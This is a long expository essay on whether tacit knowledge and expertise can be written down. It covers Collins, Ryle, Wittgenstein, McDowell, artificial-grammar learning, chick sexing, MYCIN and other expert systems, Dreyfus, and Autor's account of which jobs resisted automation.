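Collins's traffic example has become less convincing since 2010, because driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city streets. Companies limit where the taxis go, and people at a control centre can help when one gets stuck, but machines can evidently cope with more city traffic than the example suggests. That doesn't mean anyone has written the collective knowledge down, since developers train much of the software on recorded driving. Language models, which train on what whole societies have written, raise the same question on a larger scale,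 and Collins has since turned to them.

Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. A cyclist who can't get across a busy junction may have poor balance, or may not know that drivers there never stop for cyclists. Similarly, if a recipient model predicts how radiologists in one hospital will read an AI model's report but fails in another, the cause might be collective knowledge. For example, one hospital may expect doctors to follow up every faint shadow, while the other considers this a waste of the clinic's time. A simpler possibility is that the hospitals use different scanners and nobody told the researchers, in which case asking one question would fix the problem.

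### Can a society know something?

According to Taber's review of the 2010 book, Collins locates collective knowledge in society, whose members' brains connect with one another somewhat as neurons do within a single brain. On this view, individuals are "parasites" that feed on this knowledge. Many people would find it hard to accept that a society can know things, since it has no brain of its own.

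Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins confuses the collective with the social. Collins's evidence shows that people learn by interacting with one another, but not that a group possesses some further knowledge that its members share. Turner thinks that how individuals come to understand and interpret each other can explain everything that collective knowledge is meant to explain.

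Suppose, for example, that three cyclists cross the same junction safely. One has learnt to watch drivers' faces, another watches the cars' front wheels, and the third waits until a car has stopped. What they have learnt may have nothing in common except the result, though an observer might say that they share the local knowledge of how to cross. Each has formed habits that work well enough with other people's habits.

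Collins could answer that a society still sets the standard of success. If local drivers stop giving way at the junction, a rider's old habit becomes a mistake, though nothing in her has changed. Turner's account can explain this too, since the drivers' new habits are facts about individual drivers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what sort of thing the knowledge is, and both sides would expect a newcomer to learn by riding in traffic. Turner's version is easier to use when building a recipient model, because everything b needs to contain is in one person's abilities and habits, although the researcher would still need to know how other people behave to say when that person is right.

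Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, also rejects the idea that tacit knowledge consists of something like sentences, which people retrieve when they put it into words. He argues that they construct a statement for a particular audience, using their ability to understand others. The cyclist might warn a visitor from abroad which side to ride on, and tell a local teenager to watch for car doors. If this is right, asking whether anyone could write down all their knowledge is a little misleading, because what they would need to write depends on the reader.

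### Showing instead of telling

In a 2013 book, Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton argue that tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that depends on context, and that people can articulate it, though not in general terms. For example, a baker who can't define the right texture can still press the dough and say "it should feel like this". An apprentice with his hands in the dough will know exactly what she means, but her words are useless to someone who isn't there.

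This conflicts with Polanyi's account of recognition. He says that he can pick out his own raincoat among twenty others, although he doesn't clearly know how. But someone who recognised his raincoat by the way the sleeve hangs from the shoulder might be paying close attention to both, and lack only a tailor's vocabulary. He would then know how he recognised it, and could show someone else by pointing to the sleeve, though he could not describe it in a letter.

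Polanyi thought that pointing, like other instruction, leaves a gap for the learner to bridge. When a teacher points at some dough, her apprentice has to work out whether she means its colour, its warmth or its texture. Gascoigne and Thornton would say that an apprentice who is already familiar with bakery work usually has nothing to work out. Each description is plausible for some apprentices. A complete beginner may well have to guess, and the teacher can often check his guess by handing him another piece of dough.

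Showing, unlike a text, needs the right object at the right moment. A photograph or film can preserve some of what a teacher shows, such as the colour of a crust, but not the feel of the dough. A manual can also combine stating and showing by printing "like this" next to a good photograph, so the line between the two is not very sharp.

Research on recipient models already uses this kind of articulation. In the saliency-map study by Yang and colleagues, people could use drawings to show what mattered in a picture without explaining how they recognised a toaster. The drawings for one picture gave no general rule for the next, as one would expect from Gascoigne and Thornton's view.

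## Does an infinite regress show that skill is more than following rules?

A teacher who hands her apprentice some dough and says "like this" relies on him to take the gesture the right way. She relies on him in the same way when she gives him a written rule. If he applies it wrongly, she can write a second rule about how to apply the first, but he has to apply that one correctly too. Philosophers call a series like this, in which each step needs another before it, an infinite regress. Lewis Carroll found one in logic, Ryle found one in intelligent action, and Wittgenstein found one in the meaning of rules. Many of their readers have concluded that skill can't consist in following rules.

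### Carroll's tortoise

The oldest of these arguments is a comic dialogue from 1895, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The two characters discuss a step in Euclid's geometry:

(A) Two things that equal a third are equal to each other.
(B) These two sides of the triangle both equal a third line.
(Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but says he doesn't yet accept another statement:

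(C) If A and B are true, then Z is true.

Achilles asks the tortoise to accept C, and he does. Achilles now expects him to accept Z, but the tortoise points out that he could accept A, B and C and still doubt that Z follows from them. He makes Achilles write down a further statement, D, which says that Z does follow from them. The tortoise accepts D, but then they need E. Some months later Achilles is still writing. The tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more.

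The argument runs as follows:

1. A reader who accepts A and B but not C has no logical obligation to accept Z.
2. So Achilles must first get her to accept C as an extra premise.
3. However many premises she accepts, there is always a further statement that Z follows from them, and she may not have accepted it.
4. So no list of premises ever obliges her to accept Z.

Achilles goes wrong when he agrees that the argument needs C as a further premise. Z follows from A and B whether or not anybody accepts C. If a reader can't see this, adding C to her premises won't help, because inferring Z from A, B and C takes the same ability.

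Logicians avoid the problem by distinguishing premises from rules of inference. A premise is a statement on the list, and a rule of inference allows someone to add a new statement to the list. For example, one rule allows anyone who has "P" and "if P then Q" to add "Q". Nobody could derive anything new from premises alone, even a million of them, but a logician can prove a few things from rules alone, such as "if P then P".

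Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Philosophers now treat the dialogue as a classic.

### Ryle's chess player

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, retold Carroll's puzzle with a dull pupil in place of the tortoise and applied the lesson to practical skills. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it or may not see how it applies.

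Ryle was attacking the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the person thinks about a rule first. His main argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act, which she can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. If she does it stupidly, for instance by picking an irrelevant rule, it won't make her next act intelligent.
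4. So she must consider the rule intelligently, and by the first step she must therefore consider another rule beforehand.
5. The same applies to that rule, so she can never begin.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compares it to a world in which nobody has any money to start with, so nobody can borrow any. He concludes that knowing a rule of inference is an ability that people exercise by reasoning well rather than by citing the rule.

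He also argues that knowing facts depends on knowing how. Suppose a man can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list. Somebody tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, but he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would say that he no longer knows the distance he recites. The clerk who memorised why the bridge fell was in much the same position.

### Wittgenstein's "add 2"

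Ryle's regress is about how an intelligent act gets started. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, asks what makes an act agree with a rule at all. He imagines a pupil who has learnt to continue series of numbers and has passed tests up to 1000. His teacher tells him to keep adding 2, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he says that he went on in the same way. Apparently he takes "add 2" as most people would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000:

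next(n) = n + 2 if n is below 1000
next(n) = n + 4 if n is from 1000 to 1999
next(n) = n + 6 if n is from 2000 to 2999

This rule agrees with the ordinary one for all 500 steps from 0 to 1000. More examples would not rule out every alternative, because any finite list of numbers fits infinitely many formulas. For example, the formula

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when n is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but 34 when n is 5.

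The teacher could try stating the rule instead of giving examples. Suppose she tells him always to write the next number but one. If he thinks that the next number after 1000 is 1002, he will write 1004 and believe that he has obeyed her. She could then explain "next", but he might misunderstand that too. The general argument is this:

1. Suppose that a rule tells people what to do only once they have interpreted it.
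2. Whatever somebody does, some interpretation of the rule makes it correct and another makes it wrong.
3. A further rule could say which interpretation to use, but people would have to interpret that rule as well.
4. So nothing anybody does would ever agree or conflict with a rule.

Wittgenstein thinks the conclusion is absurd and the first step is mistaken. A forum thread, *The paradox (formulated by Wittgenstein)*, quotes the passage in which he traces the paradox to the habit of placing one interpretation behind another. In his view, people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and their actions show that they have grasped it. Training leads them to respond to "add 3" in the same way. It works because they react to the training alike, just as most people who see a pointing hand look from the wrist to the fingertip and beyond. Someone who naturally looked the other way would be hard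 to correct by pointing.

McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, observes that it is natural to think of learning what a word means as like signing a contract, which commits the learner to using the word in certain ways from then on. Wittgenstein's pupil is a problem for this view because he sincerely believes he is keeping the contract. Philosophers still disagree about whether Wittgenstein rejected the idea of such a commitment or only a bad explanation of it.

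### The intellectualist reply

For decades most philosophers accepted Ryle's view that knowing how is different in kind from knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* traces the recent revival of the debate to a 2001 article by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended intellectualism. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding, w, such that

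Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle

and she thinks of w in a "practical" manner. This makes knowing how similar to knowing where or when to do something, which also seems to consist in knowing a fact.

Stanley and Williamson reconstruct Ryle's regress as an argument against intellectualism, the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* separates the argument's premises. Anyone who does something uses her knowledge of how to do it. If intellectualism is true, that is knowledge of a fact. To use knowledge of a fact, she must contemplate the fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do that, which requires contemplating another fact, and so on.

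An intellectualist can reject the premise about contemplation, because people often use what they know without consulting it. *Skill* quotes the philosopher Carl Ginet's example of a man who turns the knob and pushes the door as he leaves a room. He automatically uses his knowledge that this will open the door. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) attributes the opposite impression to the false assumption that knowledge of facts is contemplative by nature and has no direct role in action.

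The other premise is also too strong. Someone who trips over a step doesn't use knowledge of how to tumble, though a clown who tumbles on purpose does. If the premise covers only intentional acts, the regress stops as soon as somebody contemplates a fact without intending to, as a driver does when she sees a red light and brakes.

This is a good defence of Stanley and Williamson's view, but it gives up the doctrine Ryle attacked, since they agree that intelligent action need not begin with thinking about a rule. Ryle had also anticipated the suggestion that a good chess player knows the maxims "implicitly". He called it a "shuffle", because a player might have this implicit knowledge and still play foolishly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* similarly warns that intellectualists beg the question against him if they assume that mental states of this kind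 explain intelligence.

*Against Intellectualism*, by the philosopher Alva Noë, suggests that a regress argument close to Ryle's succeeds. One candidate replaces contemplating a fact with merely using one's knowledge of it, on the premise that using this knowledge requires knowing how to use it. Stanley answers that Ryle would then face a regress too, because using one's knowledge of how to do something would presumably require knowing how to use that knowledge.

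Brian Weatherson offers a more promising version of the regress argument. A chess player who thinks of the right maxim at the right moment has done something intelligent, even if the maxim just came to her. If every intelligent performance draws on knowing how, and knowing how is knowledge of facts, then she must draw on another fact to think of the maxim. She must also draw on that fact intelligently, which requires a further fact, and so on. Intellectualists can reply that her choice is evidence of her knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, even though no knowledge guided it. That reply stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why the right maxim occurs to her and not to her opponent, which is what puzzled Ryle.

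### What "practically" adds

Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." She is right and he believes her, so he now knows that this way of swimming is a way he could swim. But he still couldn't swim if he fell in. Stanley and Williamson would say that he knows the right fact but doesn't think of it practically.

People can think of the same fact in ways that lead them to act differently. A man in a shop might see on a security screen that a customer's bag is open without realising that he is the customer. He will close it only when he thinks "my bag is open". According to *Practical Modes of Presentation*, Stanley and Williamson argue by analogy with such cases that there must also be a practical way of thinking about an action.

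The analogy may show that a practical way of thinking exists, but it doesn't explain what it is. If the beginner can think of swimming practically only when he is able to swim, his ability seems to explain everything that the practical way of thinking was meant to explain. Yet intellectualists generally want to keep knowing how separate from being able, since a pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play. A review of *Know How* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests that many philosophers may have confused the two.

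Stanley later tried to do without the practical way of thinking. He pointed out that "you could swim like that" may mean that the beginner could do it after training, or that he could do it now, in his present physical state. Stanley argued that only knowing the second fact would amount to knowing how. But the Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample from Ephraim Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, also argues that appealing to a practical way of thinking does not solve the original problem.

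The clearest account of "practically" comes from Carlotta Pavese, who compares it to a computer program. A program divides a task into operations that a particular system can already perform. A processor that can add but not multiply might work out 6 × 4 with these instructions:

Start with 0
Add 6
Repeat until you have added 6 four times

A processor with a multiplication circuit needs only one instruction to multiply two numbers. On Pavese's account, a person thinks of a task practically if she represents it through instructions she can execute. "Knead until smooth" may be a single operation for a baker but not for a beginner or a bread machine. Some critics doubt that even this account fits physical skill, because the brain seems to represent movements without concepts.

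Pavese's version brings the two sides closer because, like Ryle, she has the instructions end in things the person can simply do. They still disagree about whether the whole structure is knowledge of a fact, but either answer leaves open whether anyone can write the skill down. "That is a way to swim" is easy to write, but a beginner who reads it learns almost nothing. If Ryle is right that the swimmer has an ability instead, a physiologist might still describe it in detail.

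### How far the regress reaches

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, draws a modest conclusion from the regress. Following assembly instructions itself takes skills, such as knowing how to use a screwdriver. If every skill needed instructions, people would need an endless series of instructions for following instructions, so they must be able to use at least some skills without them. The philosopher Peter Winch went much further. According to Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, he took Carroll's dialogue to illustrate the general truth that a human activity "can never be summed up in a set of explicit precepts".

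Hertzberg's conclusion follows from the regress, but Winch's doesn't. A person must do something besides consult rules, but that doesn't prevent us from describing what she does. Ryle himself thought we can always explain, in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. In his view, Aristotle extracted rules of reasoning from people who already reasoned well, and Mrs Beeton did the same for cooking. "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed," he wrote. He thought such rules were useful mainly to learners.

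Polanyi's account of how people rely on clues raises separate doubts about whether a description could be complete. The regress can't support those doubts, because it applies to easy tasks as much as to hard ones. Adding 2 requires the same ability to apply a rule without consulting another rule, yet anyone can write one-line instructions for it. The regress therefore can't explain why reading an X-ray is harder to write down than adding 2.

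Machines show how a series of rules can end. Suppose a program stores Carroll's A, B and C as data. It will do nothing with them until a programmer gives it a procedure, such as "find an 'if' statement whose conditions are all on the list, and add its conclusion". It will then write down Z without needing D. The procedure is also a text, and another program may have to translate it into simpler instructions. But after a few levels, the processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, without looking up a rule for doing so.

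Wittgenstein's problem returns when we ask which rule the machine is following. A counter that stores numbers in eight bits can only hold values from 0 to 255. If it keeps adding 2, it will go from 252 to 254 and then to 0. An engineer might call this a fault if people want the machine for ordinary addition, or correct if they want it to start again at 256. The circuits are the same in both cases. Wittgenstein also observes that we talk about a machine's future movements as if they were already in it, and forget that its parts might bend or melt. So a machine can execute a rule without needing a second rule to interpret it, but its workings alone don't determine what would count as a mistake.

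The regress does limit what a text can teach. A manual is useless to a reader who can't already follow some instructions, and a longer manual won't supply that ability. In the recipient model c = R(e, b), a bank can keep expanding its explanation e with guidance on how to read it, but the applicant's background b must already contain some of what he needs. A researcher can still try to describe that background, since nobody expects the applicant to consult her description.

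### McDowell on virtue

Moral judgement is a harder test than arithmetic. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. A kind person reliably recognises when a situation calls for kindness. It is tempting to suppose that she works from a general principle and deduces what to do:

In any situation of type K, do X
This is a situation of type K
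Therefore do X

McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best moral generalisations hold only for the most part. Someone who turned her moral outlook into a code, however carefully, would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, although she hadn't changed her mind. One of McDowell's examples is a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. If she made this a rule, the next party might be her sister's farewell, or a friend might want to be alone. She could add exceptions for these cases and then meet another case they didn't cover.

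McDowell argues that the lack of a formula doesn't show that a kind person's judgements are inconsistent. An opponent could object that, without a principle, she would be reacting to each case separately and would only seem to be applying the same idea of kindness throughout. McDowell replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to "add 2". Even with this formula, people's answers agree only if they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Moral judgement relies on the same shared sense, only more obviously.

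McDowell also thinks that a hidden formula would make moral learning harder to explain. A child sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and can then handle new cases. If this required a universal principle, she would have to guess it from very little instruction. He finds it easier to believe that, given human nature and a shared way of life, such teaching changes which similarities she notices.

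Wittgenstein's argument therefore only removes an objection to McDowell's view. It can't show that morality has no code, because adding 2 also depends on shared reactions and does have a code. McDowell's evidence against a moral code is his claim that exceptions to moral rules never run out. He thinks this should be plain to anyone without prejudice, and he offers no proof.

Some defenders of moral principles reply that he is looking for the wrong kind of principle. On a view that goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, a principle can state what always counts for or against an action without stating what to do. The decision then depends on all the relevant considerations together. A friend's distress is always a reason to stay with him, and having promised a sister something is always a reason to do it. When the two conflict, one reason outweighs the other, but neither principle has an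 exception. A short list of such principles might cover everything that matters morally, even if no list of verdicts could.

The reply leaves the weighing to judgement. If somebody also fixed the weights, the code would resemble the bank's loan formula. McDowell denies that virtue works by weighing reasons. When courage requires a person to stay at her post, he says, the danger is no reason at all for her to leave, so she doesn't weigh it against her reasons for staying. A defender of principles could write a condition for when danger counts, but McDowell would expect that condition to have exceptions too. Neither side has shown whether the list of conditions would ever end.

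McDowell accepts that a scientist who knew enough physiology might have good grounds to expect someone to write 1002 after 1000. But he imagines a man who writes 1002 and 1004 as expected while feeling that mere habit has replaced his reason. A physiologist could predict the man's numbers and miss that he no longer sees himself as following the rule. A statistical model might likewise predict most of a kind person's decisions without containing any principle that she would recognise as her reason for them.

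## What happened when people tried to write expertise down as rules?

One way to find out whether a skill has a finite number of rules is to start writing them down. It helps to begin with a skill so small that someone already knows all its rules because they made them up.

### Strings of letters

The psychologist Arthur Reber invented such a skill in the 1960s. His artificial grammars are diagrams of points joined by lettered arrows. A string is grammatical if you can spell it by following the arrows from the entrance to an exit. In a version with the letters M, R, T, V and X, the strings MTTVRX and VXVT are grammatical and MXVT is not. People study some grammatical strings, often without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that rules exist, but not what they are, and asks them which new strings follow the rules. Most people do better than chance but can't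 state the rules. According to the review *Implicit Learning*, a great many later experiments have confirmed this.

Reber concluded that people had unconsciously absorbed the structure of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people had only noticed which letters occur next to each other, since the strings contained just 14 of the 25 possible pairs. They gave 59 students 20 grammatical strings to study for ten minutes, and another 30 students only a list of pairs. The first group then sorted about 62% of new strings correctly and the second group 57%, where guessing would give 50%. But some test strings began with a letter that the grammar doesn't allow there, which nobody could learn from a list of pairs. Without those strings, the first group scored 59.3% and the second 61.0%. With groups of this size, the true difference could be from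 about 2 points in favour of studying whole strings to 5 points in favour of studying pairs.

A second experiment showed that people learn slightly more than the pairs. The string VRXV contains only permitted pairs, but the grammar never lets a string begin with VR. Perruchet and Pacteau scored people by the percentage of ungrammatical strings they rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing scores zero. People scored 19.6 on strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 on strings with a permitted pair in the wrong place.

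The dispute is also about how much of this people can report. In a third experiment, 58 students studied the strings and then rated, from 1 to 6, how sure they were that they had seen each pair. They gave an average of 4.4 to pairs they had seen and 3.3 to the rest. If they had rejected every string that contained an unrecognised pair, they would have scored 18.9 on the sorting test, close to the 17.2 of the students who took it. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for their sorting. In both studies, people might still have been using something other than fragments. A student who recognised the pair TV on a list might also have been unable to write it down without seeing it first.

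Reber's evidence for deeper knowledge included an anagram experiment, in which people who had studied some of a grammar's strings rearranged scrambled letters into new strings. How often they produced each pair of letters was almost uncorrelated with how often it occurred in the strings they had studied (0.04), but strongly correlated with how often it occurred in all the strings the grammar allows (0.72). Perruchet and Pacteau replied that the scrambled letters came from the unseen strings, which limited the pairs that anyone could make. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau later examined the result in more detail in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*. They have more difficulty explaining why people still do somewhat better than chance after an experimenter replaces every letter with a new one. Knowledge of particular pairs can't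 explain that, although people may notice patterns of repetition, such as a double letter in the middle.

The evidence that people acquire the whole grammar is therefore weak, but they do seem to use more knowledge than they can report unprompted. The findings also depend heavily on the test. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* that judging whether a string is grammatical already requires conscious reflection, so they study how well people recall sequences instead.

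Both kinds of text exist for this skill, whatever people are conscious of. A computer with Reber's diagram would sort every string correctly. People who studied the list of pairs learnt most of what others had picked up from examples.

### Sexing chicks from a sheet of instructions

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to separate male chicks from females on the first day, before paying to feed them. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent with her thumbs and looks at the "bead", a swelling the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. She can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. Philosophers often cite the skill as an example of tacit knowledge.

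Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 pictures. Comparing the circled beads, they saw that the male ones bulged outwards and the female ones were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then wrote a sheet of instructions, which took about a minute to read, for novices to follow. Novices were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above them. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male. A flat one, or a pointed one like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female.

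| | Correct on the 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice doesn't explain the improvement, because novices who took the test twice without instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. The novices who received instructions also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between their scores and the professionals' on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

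This doesn't mean a minute's reading turns a novice into an expert. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types. A professional with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape better, but the novices had never held a chick. Their accuracy would also have been too low for commercial work. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. At 89.8%, a novice would have lost about 2.7 cents per chick.

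Professionals reached 95% accuracy after about two and a half months and then spent years learning unusual types. One said there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram like the one on the instruction sheet, but *Tacit knowledge second stab* (Thornton, 2020) cites a history of the trade in which sexers often learnt from diagrams and later outgrew them. Biederman and Shiffrar thought that an album of rare types could shorten the training a good deal. So one short rule covers most chicks, and the rest of the skill may be largely knowledge of exceptions that nobody had collected in a form trainees could study.

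### MYCIN and the knowledge bottleneck

Engineers began writing expertise down on a larger scale in the 1970s. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and has a separate procedure for applying them. One of the best known is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. It had about 500 rules, such as this one:

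If the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a violet stain),
and it is a coccus (it is round),
and it grows in chains,
then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The program works backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the organism is a streptococcus, it looks for rules that end in that conclusion and checks their conditions, either by applying other rules or by asking the doctor. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, the program combines them:

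0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in which eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who had proposed them. They considered 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. MYCIN's lead over the best of the five was only two judgements out of 80, which suggests that it did about as well as they did. Doctors never used it routinely. A consultation meant typing answers at a terminal, often for half an hour, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

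Students could not learn much medicine from the rules either. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN for teaching and explained in 1983 why this was difficult. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight without giving the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth. The program can apply the rule without the reason, but a student needs it to tell when a doctor might sensibly break the rule for a child whose life is in danger.

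Edward Feigenbaum, who helped to found the field of expert systems, regarded extracting rules from specialists as its main bottleneck. A "knowledge engineer" would interview a specialist, write some rules and run them on a few cases. The specialist would object to a result and mention a condition that had not occurred to her earlier. Specialists tended to give a textbook account of their work, and much of what they relied on came out only when the program made a mistake. New rules could also interfere with old ones. With 500 rules, there are 124,750 pairs that might interact. Most don't, but the engineers had to find the ones that did.

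Even a successful expert system needed constant upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. It reportedly saved the company millions of dollars a year, but it grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to revise many of them every year as the products changed. Many companies abandoned their expert systems around 1990, but programs built from hand-written rules still calculate taxes, check whether people qualify for benefits and warn pharmacists about dangerous combinations of drugs. In most of these jobs, people had already stated the rules, so programmers had little to extract from experts.

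### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble much earlier. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he rejected the assumption that people could formalise all knowledge as rules. He argued that which facts matter depends on the situation, and that a rule for picking out the relevant ones would start a regress like Ryle's. He also argued that people understand situations partly because they have bodies and needs, which computers lack.

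In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people acquire skills. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, the learner relies on rules less and less, and an expert driver sees what to do because the situation resembles others she has met. If a knowledge engineer asks an expert for her rules, the expert has to go back to the ones she learnt as a beginner. The brothers therefore predicted that no system built from experts' rules would consistently match the experts at tasks that rely on this kind of perception.

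Later events support much of this prediction. The knowledge bottleneck is roughly what one would expect from the brothers' account, and hand-written rules never came close to covering common sense, although Douglas Lenat's Cyc project paid people to write them for decades. The prediction did less well in medicine, where specialists rated MYCIN's treatments as highly as their colleagues'. The Dreyfuses could answer that the test used written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patients and decided which facts to record.

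Chick sexing, one of the Dreyfuses' own examples, supports both sides. Thornton says their account seems to imply that not even the sexers could explain how they did it, but a year after that account, Biederman and Shiffrar showed that a few sentences can convey much of the visual skill. The professionals also said they matched chicks to types they had seen before, as the Dreyfuses would expect.

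Dreyfus was wrong to infer that computers themselves would fail. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human expert does. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learnt to play better than any earlier program by playing against itself, given only the rules. Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than hand-written rules because they learn from cases, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human bodies and needs. AI models with no body now recognise objects, translate between languages and discuss almost any subject. His argument was strongest against hand-written rules, though he often presented it as an argument about computers in general.

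### Too expensive to write down, or impossible?

Some economists blame cost for many of these difficulties. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that researchers were calling far too much knowledge tacit. They accepted that people may be unable to articulate some of it, but set that part aside as of little interest to economists. They thought most of the rest stays unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth.

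Suppose a manual costs £60,000 to write and test, and saves £3,000 of personal training for each person who uses it. An employer should pay for the manual only if it has more than 20 trainees, and otherwise let them learn from a colleague. On this view, the laser builders Collins studied had little reason to write a complete manual, because only a few laboratories wanted one and the design kept changing.

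Cowan, David and Foray also describe a "displaced codebook", a text that the members of a group have learnt so thoroughly that they no longer consult or mention it. An outsider who never sees the text will assume their knowledge is tacit. If Thornton's source is right about the diagrams, chick sexers are an example.

This correction is useful, but cost explains less than it appears to. Hatcheries charged 35 cents for a mistake and employed people for years while they learnt rare types, so a good album would probably have paid for itself. But somebody has to discover which features matter before anyone can make one, and nobody can budget for a discovery as they could for printing. If the cost of codification includes every discovery that might be necessary, "too expensive to write down" describes any skill that nobody has managed to write down, including one that nobody ever could.

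Management researchers were more optimistic. Nonaka and Takeuchi, who wrote the account of the home bread machine that Collins and Ribeiro tested, hold that companies create knowledge by converting it from one form to another. In socialisation, an apprentice picks up a skill by working beside a master. In externalisation, someone puts the skill into words or diagrams. In combination, people join one text to another, and in internalisation they practise what they have read until it becomes tacit again.

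For the bread machine, the apprentice was Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer. She described the baker's movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch" and told them when the propeller should move faster or more strongly. The engineers added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back while the propeller turned. Nonaka and Takeuchi say that after a year of trial and error, the machine reproduced the baker's technique.

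Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, argues that this theory misreads Polanyi by treating tacit knowledge as rules that nobody has articulated yet. For Polanyi, even using a map requires tacit knowledge, because a traveller has to match it to the street she is standing in. Tsoukas also argues that Tanaka could not convert her skill into explicit knowledge, because to describe it she had to stop kneading and think about kneading, which is a different activity. He thinks she put only the technical part into words. Her phrase drew the engineers' attention to something they had overlooked, as a teacher does when she says "look at this".

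Tsoukas is right about Polanyi, but his argument about attention is weaker, because Tanaka could stop kneading and then describe the movement, as a pianist can write down her fingering. Nonaka and Takeuchi's own story gives better evidence that her description left something out, since the engineers also had to go to the hotel and knead dough before they could understand the process. "Twisting stretch" was evidently not enough for people who had never touched dough. It became useful once they had the right background, much as an explanation e depends on the recipient's background b. But that may satisfy a company that wants to sell bread machines, because it needs a phrase that helps its engineers, whether or not the phrase contains everything the baker knew.

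### Which jobs resisted automation

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used the idea that we know more than we can tell to explain changes in the job market. A conventional program does only what a programmer has written, so it can replace a worker only where somebody can state the steps of the task. Bookkeepers and filing clerks did a lot of work whose steps could be stated, and their share of employment fell. The tasks that were hard to automate were in two groups at opposite ends of the pay scale. Managers and lawyers solve unfamiliar problems and persuade people, while cleaners and waiters move around untidy rooms and respond to whoever is in them. Autor argued that this helps explain why employment grew in well-paid and badly paid jobs but fell in jobs with middling pay.

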